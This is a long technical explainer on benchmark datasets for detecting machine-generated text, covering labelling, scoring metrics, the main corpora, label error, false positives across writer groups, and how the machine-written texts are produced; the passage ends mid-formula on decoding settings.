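# Benchmark datasets for detecting machine-generated text: class balance, generator coverage, data splits and reproducibility

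## What a detection benchmark contains and how detectors are scored

A benchmark dataset for machine-generated text detection is a collection of texts, each labelled as written by a person or by a language model. Researchers use it to train and compare detectors, which are programs that score how likely a text is to be machine-written. A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model that produced a given text is called its generator. Interest in detectors grew sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the datasets are older. OpenAI published a large collection of output from its model GPT-2 in 2019.

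Most benchmark builders follow similar steps. They collect human texts from one or more domains, which are kinds of text with a common source or purpose, such as news or product reviews. They turn the title or opening words of each text into a prompt and give it to one or more generators. Then they clean the output and divide all the texts into a part for training detectors and a part for testing them. They publish the result so that people can compare detectors on the same data. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) complain in *RAID* that people who propose a detector typically generate their own test data, which makes claims of 99% accuracy hard to verify.

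### The binary task and its neighbours

The core task is a binary decision about whether a person or a machine wrote a given text. *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) adds two other tasks, and a detector that does well at one of the three may be unable to attempt the others.

Attribution means naming the generator. In one benchmark, the possible answers are six models and "human". Doctoral students and postdocs in language processing, given five practice examples and only four possible answers, were right 21% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Boundary detection uses texts that a person started and a model continued. The detector predicts the position of the word where the switch happens, and is scored by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

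The people who assemble a dataset know where each text came from, but how they label texts that mix human and machine writing is a matter of convention. For one test set of the corpus *MAGE* (2023), Li, Li and colleagues ran both human and machine texts through a paraphrasing model and labelled every result machine-written. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) describes a corpus in which a machine text keeps its label after human-written content replaces a quarter of its sentences. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) is stricter and includes only datasets whose machine texts a model wrote from scratch, on the grounds that rewriting a human text is closer to co-writing. A detector that labels a paraphrased human film review "human" is therefore wrong under *MAGE*'s rule but arguably not under another.

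### What one record holds

Each text has its own row in the dataset. The row below is invented, except for the prompt, which follows RAID's template for paper abstracts. Most of the fields follow the schema in *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese corpus; the last two are additions.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 48213 |
| Text | "We study the spread of heat in layered materials and show that…" |
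| Label | machine |
| Domain | paper abstracts |
| Generator | ChatGPT, with the exact version |
| Prompt | Write the abstract for the academic paper titled "Heat flow in layered materials". |
| Paired human text | 1107 (the real abstract of that paper) |
| Decoding settings | temperature 1, no repetition penalty |
| Split | test |

In a row for a human text, the fields for prompt, paired text and decoding settings are empty. Decoding settings control how a generator picks each token from the probabilities it computes.

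Published corpora often record less than this. According to Li and colleagues, MAGE's files have three columns, and the third combines all the remaining information in one string. For example, "roct_machine_continuation_flan_t5_large" marks a text that the model FLAN-T5-large produced by continuing a human opening. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for building and running detection tests, records the model, a prompt identifier and the decoding settings for each machine text. This is good practice. Dugan and colleagues note that some earlier datasets omit the decoding strategy, so nobody can regenerate the machine half.

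Labels also need care because benchmarks code them differently. MAGE and C-ReD code human text as 1 and machine text as 0, while MGTEVAL does the reverse. Scoring an excellent detector with the wrong coding makes it look terrible, but that error is easy to notice. Merging two corpora with opposite codings into one training set is worse, because the only sign of the mistake is a detector that performs badly.

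### Two families of detector

Fine-tuned classifiers learn from labelled examples. Developers usually start with a language model such as RoBERTa or Longformer, which has already learned a lot about text by predicting hidden words. They add a small output layer that returns a score, then train the model on labelled texts, adjusting its weights after each batch so that machine-written texts score higher and human-written ones lower. In *MAGE*, Li and colleagues trained a Longformer this way on about 332,000 texts for five passes and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. The method therefore needs a training split, and the classifier will use any regularity in that split that separates the classes, whether it is word choice or stray line breaks.

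Zero-shot methods skip that training. They pass the text through an existing language model, read off the probability of each token, and reduce those probabilities to a single statistic. The simplest is the mean log-likelihood,

L(x) = (1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th of the text's n tokens. Perplexity is exp(−L), so a low perplexity means a predictable text. Generators favour likely tokens, and their output tends to be predictable: measured with the model LLaMA 7B, Dugan and colleagues report a mean perplexity of 9.1 for human texts and 6.6 for machine ones. The tendency has exceptions. Output from the model MPT averaged 14.0, well above the human figure.

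DetectGPT, the best-known elaboration, compares a text with altered copies of itself. A second model makes the copies by rewriting short random stretches (MAGE's tests used 100 copies with 15% of the text masked), and the detector measures how far the log-likelihood falls from the original to the average copy. The fall is usually larger for machine-generated text, which tends to be near a local maximum of probability. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the rewriting with sampling that takes less compute, and Binoculars uses a refined perplexity score. These methods need a threshold but no training split. Qing and colleagues point out that people typically use labelled data to calibrate them, so "zero-shot" is a slight exaggeration.

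Some detectors fall between the families. GLTR counts how many of a text's tokens are among a language model's top 10, 100 and 1,000 predictions, and its users usually feed the counts to a small trained classifier. Little is public about the training data of commercial services such as GPTZero and Originality, so it is difficult to tell whether they were trained on a benchmark's texts.

### From a score to a metric

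A detector's raw output is a number s. To turn it into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold δ and call a text machine-written when s ≥ δ. Suppose a detector scores 100 human-written and 100 machine-written texts, and the scores fall into four bands:

| Score | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.24 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.25–0.49 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.50–0.74 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 5 | 60 |

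With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags 80 machine-written texts (true positives, TP) and 15 human-written ones (false positives, FP). It misses 20 machine-written texts (false negatives, FN) and clears 85 human-written ones (true negatives, TN). Raising the threshold to 0.75 changes the four counts to 60, 5, 40 and 95. The usual metrics follow:

| Metric | Formula | δ = 0.50 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
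| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.842 | 0.923 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| F1, machine class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.821 | 0.727 |
| F1, human class | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.829 | 0.809 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.825 | 0.768 |
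| AUROC | see below | 0.889 | 0.889 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 gives the two classes equal weight however many texts each has.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine-written text scores above a random human-written one, with ties counting as half, and 0.5 is chance. This example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The 60 machine texts in the top band score above the 95 human texts in lower bands, which gives 60 × 95 = 5,700 pairs. The next two bands add 20 × 85 = 1,700 and 15 × 60 = 900. The 1,175 pairs that share a band are ties and add 587.5. The total is 8,887.5 out of 10,000, an AUROC of about 0.889.

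Papers differ in which of these metrics they report, and some rename them. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that its FPR is 5%, then report "accuracy" on the machine-written texts alone, which is the TPR (0.60 in the example). Li and colleagues report average recall, the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR, which is 0.825 at the lower threshold. Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *TURINGBENCH*, report F1. A paper could accurately report a score of 0.89, 0.83 or 0.60 for the same detector on the same 200 texts.

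The strongest argument is for fixing the FPR, because the more serious error is accusing someone who wrote their own text. This is not always possible. Dugan and colleagues could not get the commercial detector ZeroGPT below an FPR of 16.9% at any threshold they tried. The toy example has a milder version of the same problem. If the detector returns only the bands, every threshold that flags anything flags at least 5% of the human texts.

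A detector can also rank texts well, and so have a high AUROC, but still misclassify many of them at its default threshold. When Li and colleagues tested their Longformer on domains absent from its training data, its AUROC was 0.93, but at its default threshold it flagged 62% of the human-written texts as machine-generated. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) compared detectors on 32,000 texts, half of them human-written, and found that the order of the detectors changed with the metric and the domain. DetectGPT had the highest AUROC, at 0.742.

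### The main corpora

The most widely used corpora differ in size by a factor of ten or more, and their ratios of human to machine texts vary even more. *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) covers seven languages, and *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli) focuses on open models. Nearly all the counts below come from the papers that introduced each corpus. The counts for the GPT-2 output dataset and HC3, which pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, come from a survey, *Are AI Detectors Good Enough* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024).

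| Corpus | Human / machine texts | Generators | Domains | Published parts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 output dataset (2019) | 250,000 / 1,000,000 | GPT-2 in several sizes | web text | training, test | Gritsai and colleagues |
| TuringBench (2021) | 10,000 / 190,000 before cleaning; 168,612 in all after | 19 | news | training, validation, test at 70:10:20 | Uchendu and colleagues |
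| HC3 (2023), English | 58,500 / 26,900 | ChatGPT | question answering in several fields | – | Gritsai and colleagues |
| M4 (2023) | 35,798 / 112,097 | 6 | 11 sources | for each domain and generator, 500 texts per class for development and 500 for testing | Wang and colleagues |
| MAGE (2023) | 154,078 / 294,381 | 27 | 10 | training, validation, test, and two harder test sets | *MAGE* |
| M4GT-Bench (2024), English | 81,449 / 88,288 | 5, plus GPT-4 for testing | 6 | GPT-4 texts as a separate test | Wang and colleagues |
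| RAID (2024) | 14,971 / 509,014 | 11 | 8 | labelled training part, 10% test part without labels | Dugan and colleagues |
| DetectRL (2024) | – | – | high-risk writing, including news and social media | four evaluation tasks | Qing and colleagues |
| OpenTuringBench (2025) | – | open models | – | tests on manipulated texts, other domains and unseen models | La Cava and Tagarelli |
| C-ReD (2026), Chinese | 12,997 / 115,613 | 9 | 5 | fixed training and test parts for each domain and source | Qing and colleagues |

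Several of these numbers differ from those published elsewhere. Gritsai and colleagues swap MAGE's counts, listing 152,300 machine texts and 284,200 human ones, and wrongly describe it as a tool for evaluating generative models. Wang and colleagues leave the row for student essays out of their M4GT-Bench totals of 65,177 human and 73,288 machine texts; the table above includes it. Most of RAID's more than six million texts are altered copies, made to test whether small edits fool detectors, and its repository has since grown past ten million documents with additions in Czech, German and computer code. The version in the paper has about 15,000 human texts, a tenth as many as MAGE, and false positive rates are calculated from human texts alone.

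Four of the corpora also share data, so a detector that does well on all of them has passed something closer to one test than to four. M4GT-Bench extends M4. According to *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, the data for SemEval-2024 Task 8, a public competition, also extends M4, and a 2025 competition at the COLING conference extended the SemEval data with text from newer generators such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

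Newer collections tend to fill particular gaps. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) draws 7,200 human texts from each of ten English domains. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) takes 1,000 human texts per domain in Chinese and covers more than fully generated text. Covering the latest generators is harder. *C-ReD* appeared in April 2026, but its most recent models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3, date from 2025.

### The puzzle of near-perfect scores

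Detectors score very highly on many of these corpora. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual classifier, XLM-R, on M4's training texts and tested it on ChatGPT's output. Its accuracy was 0.996 on Reddit answers and 1.000 on paper abstracts, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 for human judges. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a competition on RAID in which every domain and generator in the test also appeared in the training data, several entrants caught over 99% of machine texts at an FPR of 5%. Gritsai and colleagues put the best competition results at up to 99.9% but report a noticeable decline on texts from elsewhere. They reasonably find the high scores odd, since detection should be getting harder as generators improve.

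In their own experiment, they drew 1,000 test texts from each dataset, half human and half machine, and applied the same few detectors to each. A fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier scored an F1 of 0.998 on HC3 and 0.765 on RuATD, a Russian corpus. Binoculars, which does not learn from a training split, scored 0.931 on HC3 and 0.333 on DAGPap22, a set of scientific excerpts. Some of that spread must reflect differences in how human-like the machine texts are, but training on a benchmark's own texts clearly raises scores too. On TuringBench, Uchendu and colleagues measured average F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.60 for three ready-made detectors and 0.85 for two ordinary classifiers fine-tuned on its training split.

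It is unclear whether the fine-tuned classifiers learned what machine writing looks like or just the length, line breaks and subject matter that one team's collection procedure happened to give each class. Either would produce 99.9% on that team's test set, so distinguishing the two requires testing the classifiers on texts that somebody else assembled in a different way.

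## Choosing the human-written texts

A benchmark has to use outside evidence to label a text "human", because nothing in the text itself proves that a person wrote it. That evidence can be the text's date, a record of somebody writing it, or a statement from whoever supplied it.

### Evidence that a person wrote a text

The easiest way to find human-written texts is to select them by date. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, describe the usual procedure as taking text from before 2022, when few people wrote with language models. *DAMAGE* (2025), for example, takes its human texts from pre-2022 collections of reviews, news, email, student essays, Wikipedia and other domains. Other papers use different cutoffs. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, count everything up to the end of 2022 as pre-ChatGPT, which includes about a month of text from after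 ChatGPT's release. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, consider 2020 a safer cutoff, since GPT-2 came out in 2019. The choice of cutoff probably matters less than what the date refers to. An early date is close to conclusive evidence of human authorship if it records when the writer finished the text, but much weaker evidence if it records when a web page first appeared and people have edited the page since.

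Supervised writing can establish who wrote a new text, but it takes time and can yield few usable texts. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write in an editor that logged every insertion, deletion and prompt. Each session took about 90 minutes and called for four texts of 350 to 450 words, the first without AI help and the other three with it. The researchers discarded any text into which the writer had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere, a rule they concede is too strict. This left 362 of 452 texts, and only 95 of those came from the condition without AI, which is very few for measuring a false positive rate. With 95 texts, one changed verdict moves the rate by about one percentage point, and a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 points.

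A keystroke log also can't rule out machine-generated text, because a writer can read an answer off a phone and retype it. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, tried to detect retyping from typing rhythm. People slow down at complex content when they compose, but mostly not when they copy. On logs from 4,971 writers, a simple classifier using seven timing features reached an AUROC of 0.83, which means it misranks about one in six pairs of composed and copied samples. Condrey works for a vendor in this field, and even on these figures, supervising writers in person provides better evidence that they wrote the text themselves.

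A platform's assurance that a text is human-written is the weakest kind of evidence, though how weak depends on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people on two crowdsourcing sites to answer a survey about drones, and recorded their typing, pasting and tab-switching. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%. Suspected use of language models was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin had no ground truth, but the gap is very wide.

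Crowd workers were using language models for paid writing tasks within months of ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that asking workers to abstain and making copy-paste harder roughly halved the rate of use, from around 30%. Paying people for new text therefore does not ensure that it is human-written unless someone also monitors the writing.

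### How label error enters

A builder who wants current writing can scrape recent web text and label all of it human. Some of it will not be. If a share e of the "human" texts came from a machine, and the detector catches those at its usual rate, the benchmark reports

measured FPR = (1 − e) · FPR + e · TPR.

Suppose 5% of the texts labelled human are actually machine-generated. A good detector with a true false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% gets a measured FPR of 5.7%. A poor one with a true FPR of 3% and a TPR of 30% gets 4.35%. The poor detector appears less likely to flag human writing because the good one catches more of the mislabelled texts, and each of these counts as a false positive.

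Nobody knows what share of a fresh scrape is machine-generated, but older text can help calibrate an estimate. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), researchers used a language model to screen survey answers from before and after 2022, and treated every flag on the older answers as a false positive. On average, they flagged 30.55% of the newer answers. The share is probably unusually high in paid survey answers and may be much lower in ordinary web text.

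The error can also go unnoticed. Chambers and Kelley tested a GPT-2 detector from 2019 on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2024, and acknowledge that some of the recent posts may be machine-written. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the detector flagged those from 2020 onwards slightly less often than older ones. One explanation they offer is that the detector cannot recognise text from newer models. If so, the TPR in the formula is so low for such text that mislabelled posts barely raise the measured FPR.

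Label errors can also arise when somebody builds the splits. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes such an error in files prepared from DetectRL, the 2024 corpus of high-risk writing. In one evaluation set, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contain machine text, as do 10,847 of the 32,574 in the matching training set. The researchers traced the records back to the source corpus, which is sound, and confirmed the swap by comparing three-character sequences. Because a third of the human labels in the evaluation set are wrong, a perfect detector would show an FPR of 33% on it.

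### Sure labels or current writing

Using older text is a good way to reduce label error, because it is less likely to be machine-generated. But people's writing changes, so a detector trained on old human text may classify newer human text as machine-generated.

Measuring this directly would require verified human text from recent years, which hardly anyone has. In June 2026, Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by imagining that language models had spread after 2010, so that a developer could trust only text from 2010 or earlier to be human. They then tested detectors on paper abstracts from the preprint server arXiv up to 2020, which are old enough to be safely human.

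In one study, researchers sampled 10,000 abstracts from every second year between 2010 and 2020. Four recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Llama 3.3 70B, produced a machine counterpart of each abstract used by summarising it, writing a new abstract from the summary and checking the grammar. The researchers fine-tuned a small classifier, DistilBERT, on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 machine ones. They tested it sentence by sentence on a separate set of 1,000 human and 1,000 machine abstracts for each year, and repeated the procedure on ten random splits.

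The classifier's false positive rate rose from 14.1% on human sentences from 2010 to 26.6% on those from 2020, although no language model had written or edited any of the text. Its scores for machine text stayed fairly stable. A lighter method, which estimates how much of a whole corpus is machine-written, also became less accurate. When trained on 2010 data, it estimated the machine-written share of purely human sentences at 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020.

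These figures come from single sentences in one domain. Single sentences are hard to classify, which helps explain why the false positive rate was already 14% at the start. Part of the drift may also come from a change in subject matter, since computer science made up a much larger share of arXiv in 2020 than in 2010. A benchmark built from old texts would still have a problem, because its subjects would be out of date too.

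Ren and colleagues reduced the drift by retraining on unlabelled text from the test year together with known machine text. The share of human sentences correctly classified then barely changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%, but the retrained classifier was worse at detecting machine text. On abstracts from 2023 and 2025, their supervised classifiers, trained on 2020 data, estimated a rise in machine writing over three times as large as the retrained classifier did. The commercial detector Pangram gave an estimate close to the retrained classifier's, so scale may also help, though the true figure for those years is unknown.

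Since 2022 the drift may have a direction. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that people pick up the style of the models they use and read, which narrows the gap between the classes. If so, a detector that learned "human" from text of 2021 will make more false accusations each year, and a benchmark with human texts from 2021 will not register any of them. (Old texts have a separate drawback, which is that language models have probably seen them in training.)

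Ren and colleagues asked prominent detection companies how to verify that recent text is human-written, and know of no solution except paying writers for verifiable text, which they say differs from other writing. The best available compromise is probably to take most of the human class from before 2022, where the labels are certain, and to report the false positive rate (FPR) separately on a small set of current texts written under supervision. A set of 95 texts could rule out an FPR of 25%, though it would be too small to establish one of 1%.

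### Why one source is not enough

If every human-written news story in a benchmark comes from one newspaper, the stories will share a house style for dates, quotations and headlines, and their files may also have distinctive line breaks. A classifier can learn to treat these features as signs of human writing. It can then score almost perfectly on held-out stories from the same newspaper but label human-written stories from other newspapers as machine-generated.

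Classifiers can also do worse when they are tested on a different domain from the one they were trained on. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on parts of RAID. With all domains mixed in both training and test, AUROC was 0.99. When they trained on one domain and tested on another, it fell to 0.80 for books to abstracts, 0.71 for abstracts to news, and 0.61 for reviews to Reddit posts. The machine texts change along with the human ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the human texts. The MAGE classifier that flagged 62% of human texts from unfamiliar domains as machine-generated is more direct evidence.

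Variety also matters for testing, because the false positive rate (FPR) depends only on the human-written texts. The published FPR is an average across the human sources, weighted by the number of texts in each. If a detector flags 1% of 900 news stories and 30% of 100 learners' essays, the published FPR is 3.9%, which describes neither group. Without the essays, it would be 1%.

### False positives by writer group

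Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, assembled the broadest test of this kind among the studies discussed here. It has 208,166 document pairs covering seven types of possible bias (demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic) and 41 subgroups. The total is a sum over subgroups, so one student's essay may count under gender and again under race. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a machine version of each human text. Basu and colleagues then ran four open detectors at their default thresholds and reported the share of human texts that each one recognised as human. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the FPR:

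| Human texts | Pairs | Desklib | E5-small | Radar | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, English learners | 3,996 | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| School essays, other students | 4,000 | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| School essays, Black students | 3,800 | 13% | 71% | 34% | 79% |
| School essays, White students | 4,000 | 14% | 79% | 35% | 83% |
| School essays, American Indian or Alaskan Native students | 184 | 35% | 83% | 39% | 87% |
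| Blogs, teenagers | 4,991 | 8% | 45% | 69% | 5% |
| Blogs, writers in their 40s | 4,985 | 20% | 72% | 74% | 4% |
| Short texts, African American Vernacular English | 19,180 | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Short texts, Standard American English | 8,070 | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |
| Text messages, Singaporean English | 10,000 | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
| Sentences in Gen Z slang | 3,280 | 88% | 96% | 96% | 1% |
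| The same sentences in standard English | 3,280 | 59% | 45% | 70% | 3% |
| News articles, left-leaning | 12,800 | 7% | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| News articles, right-leaning | 13,722 | 5% | 92% | 1% | 18% |

Within the school essays, which all come from the same source, all four detectors flagged essays by English learners more often than those by other students, by 2 to 8 points, and flagged essays by Black students slightly less often than those by White students. The highest rates on school essays were for American Indian and Alaskan Native students, who contributed only 184 pairs. The table supports a narrower claim than Basu and colleagues' conclusion that detectors penalise underrepresented styles, especially dialect and informal English.

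The differences between sources are far larger, and their direction depends on the detector. Desklib flagged 14% of White students' essays and 80% of the short texts in African American English, while ZipPy flagged 83% and 2%. ZipPy measures how well a text compresses, which depends heavily on length. The dialect groups come from different collections, so these figures don't separate the effect of dialect from those of source and length. The slang sentences allow a cleaner comparison because each has a standard equivalent, and three of the four detectors flagged the slang much more often. But single sentences are too short for most detectors to judge reliably.

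Concern about writer groups goes back to Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for the TOEFL English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average FPR on the TOEFL essays was 61.3%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*, while the detectors classified nearly all the American essays correctly. The likely cause was predictable wording. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Detectors also flagged fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, and more American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

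The 61.3% figure comes from testing seven detectors from early 2023 on 91 essays from one Chinese forum. Later tests don't provide a single figure to replace it. Chambers and Kelley cite a report by Turnitin, a detector vendor, that found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. In their own data, they found a real but small gap for a different group, with the GPT-2 detector flagging 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from comparable general forums.

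Park and colleagues used a much larger sample of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each in its original form and as revised by a native-speaking editor. On the originals from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a simple token-rank method. Much of that spread comes from using the same threshold, 0.5, for every detector. The study included no machine-generated texts, so a rate of zero doesn't show that a detector works, since one that flags nothing would get the same result.

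The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and content stay the same. Editing lowered the FPR of MAGE's classifier from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, so non-native phrasing can't be the whole problem. Non-native writers therefore face extra false positives from some detectors, and a benchmark has to measure the gap separately for each detector.

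### What to record about each source

None of these comparisons is possible unless the builder documents the human texts. One entry per source is enough, if it covers six things:

| Item | What to state | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The exact collection and version | BAID's dialect groups come from different corpora |
| Date | When the writer finished, and separately when someone collected the text | Chambers and Kelley's posts span 2010 to 2024 |
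| Licence | Whether others may copy and republish the texts | Chambers and Kelley withhold their posts for fear of misuse, so outsiders cannot rerun the test on the same data |
| Writer population | First language, age, education, and how the builder knows | Dycke and colleagues required intermediate English (level B1) or better |
| Selection rule | Every filter, with the number of texts it removed | The 60-character paste rule, part of a filter that cut 452 texts to 362 |
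| Later editing | Who changed the text afterwards, and with what tools | Park and colleagues' editors could use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but not for rewriting |

Selection rules are easy to overlook because they look like quality control. Dycke and colleagues admitted only crowd workers who had written good essays in a pilot round. This is a sensible way to get usable texts, but a false positive rate measured on those texts is weak evidence of how often a detector would flag the work of people who write badly.

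## Generating the machine-written texts

After collecting the human texts, the builder uses each one to generate machine-written counterparts. Seemingly minor decisions at this stage, such as how to word a prompt or which version of a model to run, can together change the same detector's score from perfect to no better than chance.

### One text, step by step

Dugan and colleagues describe their procedure for RAID in useful detail. For the invented paper on heat flow in the sample record earlier, it would go like this:

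1. Pick a human text, here the paper's real abstract.
2. Put its title into a template to make a prompt. Chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, get a request to write the abstract. Base models, which only continue text, get a lead-in that begins "The following is the full text of the abstract" and ends with a colon.
3. Choose a generator in a stated version, such as gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4.
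4. Choose the decoding settings.
5. Generate the text, remove the prompt, and discard the output if generation failed.
6. Store the model, prompt and settings with the text, then go back to step 2 for the next combination.

For abstracts, Dugan and colleagues used only papers from 2023 or later, so that no generator could have memorised them. But the usual practice is to take human texts from before 2022, and using later papers makes the human labels slightly less certain.

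Prompts need testing before they are used to generate thousands of texts. RAID twice checked ten outputs per model in each domain for endless repetition and remarks about the task. Base models did better when the prompt named the source website, and chat models did better when it told them not to repeat the title. Some repetition and commentary remained, and detectors can easily use leftover chat phrases to identify machine-written text.

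The rule for discarding failed outputs affects how hard the benchmark is. A text that keeps repeating one sentence is very predictable and therefore easy to detect, so deleting such texts makes the test harder. Papers rarely report how many texts were deleted. La Cava and Tagarelli report removing degenerate outputs from OpenTuringBench, but the dataset has 289,982 machine texts from seven generators, exactly seven for each of its 41,426 headlines. They presumably replaced the outputs they removed or dropped the corresponding headlines.

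For the last step, *MGTEVAL* saves each run's configuration and random seed in addition to the fields in the sample record. If a text is later paraphrased or edited, the altered copy should get its own row, with fields for the type of change and the original's identifier.

Good records don't always make it possible to generate the texts again. RAID's paper gives two different versions of the model behind its GPT-3 texts, text-davinci-002 in a table and text-davinci-003 in the description. OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003 by January 2024. Cohere does not give version numbers for its "command" model. For closed models like these, which are available only through the company's service, the dataset's builder has to publish the generated texts.

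### What the prompt lets a detector learn

The more of the human text a generator sees, the more its output resembles that text in ways that have nothing to do with who wrote it. Prompts fall along a range:

| Prompt contains | What the two classes share | What a detector can use besides wording |
|---|---|---|
| Title | subject | length, structure, missing or invented facts |
| Opening words | subject, tone, first facts | where the text begins, drift away from the opening |
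| Summary | main points | lost detail |
| Full text, for rewriting | nearly all content | very little, but the label is open to dispute |

Prompting with a title is closest to how many people use chat models, which is to request a whole text on a subject. It also leaves the generator the most freedom. A headline contains few details of what happened, so a model given nothing else has to write vaguely or make details up. La Cava and Tagarelli used headlines from HuffPost articles of 2012 to 2022 and gave each model the article's date, which should reduce references to later events. The machine articles were shorter and harder to read than the real ones and shared almost no phrasing with them. Detectors trained on these texts separated human from machine writing with F1 scores mostly above 0.9, though some of that success may come from recognising HuffPost's reporting.

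Dugan and colleagues wanted RAID's prompts to resemble those people really write, so they did not ask for a particular length. As a result, the GPT-3 texts are shorter than the human texts, averaging 186 tokens against 379. This difference is realistic, but a detector could use it to tell the two apart.

Continuation prompts make machine texts more similar to human ones, because the opening sets the subject, the tone and often the names. For *MAGE*, Li and colleagues gave each of 27 models the first 30 words of a human text and asked for the rest. The dataset builder must then either keep those 30 words, so that every machine text begins with human writing, or remove them, so that machine texts start partway through, perhaps mid-sentence, which a detector can learn to look for.

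Thirty words is also a large part of a very short text. For *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to add texts from newer models to MAGE. They had to discard three of the new texts, all from a collection of five-sentence stories, because these were identical to the human originals.

Having a model rewrite human texts is the best way to isolate differences in wording, because the content stays almost the same. However, the "machine-written" label is less certain, because much of the human author's work remains. Generating texts from summaries, as Ren and colleagues did, is a compromise that keeps the main points without the original sentences.

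In MAGE, Li and colleagues prompted every generator to continue real human writing. They also gave OpenAI's models two other kinds of prompt, one with just a topic and one with a topic and a source, such as BBC News. They then tested a Longformer that had seen no OpenAI texts in training. Texts from prompts that named a source were harder to detect than either continuations or topic-only texts. Li and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions make the output more human-like. The detector may also have struggled because the only machine-written texts it had seen in training were continuations. But topic-only texts were just as unfamiliar and were easier to detect, so Li and colleagues are probably at least partly right.

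OpenTuringBench shows how much a detector's accuracy can depend on the prompt used to generate the texts. La Cava and Tagarelli trained detectors to identify which of the seven models, or a human, had written an article from a headline. The best F1 score was 0.997, but it fell to 0.286 when the same models revised human articles and to 0.148 when they continued human articles, which is close to guessing among eight answers. Some of this fall must come from human wording that remained in the texts, but a detector that had learned to recognize each model's writing in general should still have scored higher.

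### RAID's grid of decoding settings

Greedy decoding, the simplest setting, always takes the most likely next token. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so unlikely tokens sometimes appear. Temperature adjusts how often they do. Near 0, sampling is almost greedy, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

The decoding method can greatly change how repetitive generated text is. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) scored texts on repeated word sequences within each text, with higher scores meaning less repetition. Human Wikipedia text scored 88.8. Text from GPT-2, after training on Wikipedia articles, scored 1.0 with greedy decoding and 94.9 with random sampling. A detector that catches greedy GPT-2 text may only be detecting repetition.

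RAID varies one more setting, a repetition penalty that discourages tokens the text already contains. If xᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability becomes

pᵢ ∝ exp(xᵢ / (T · θᵢ)),

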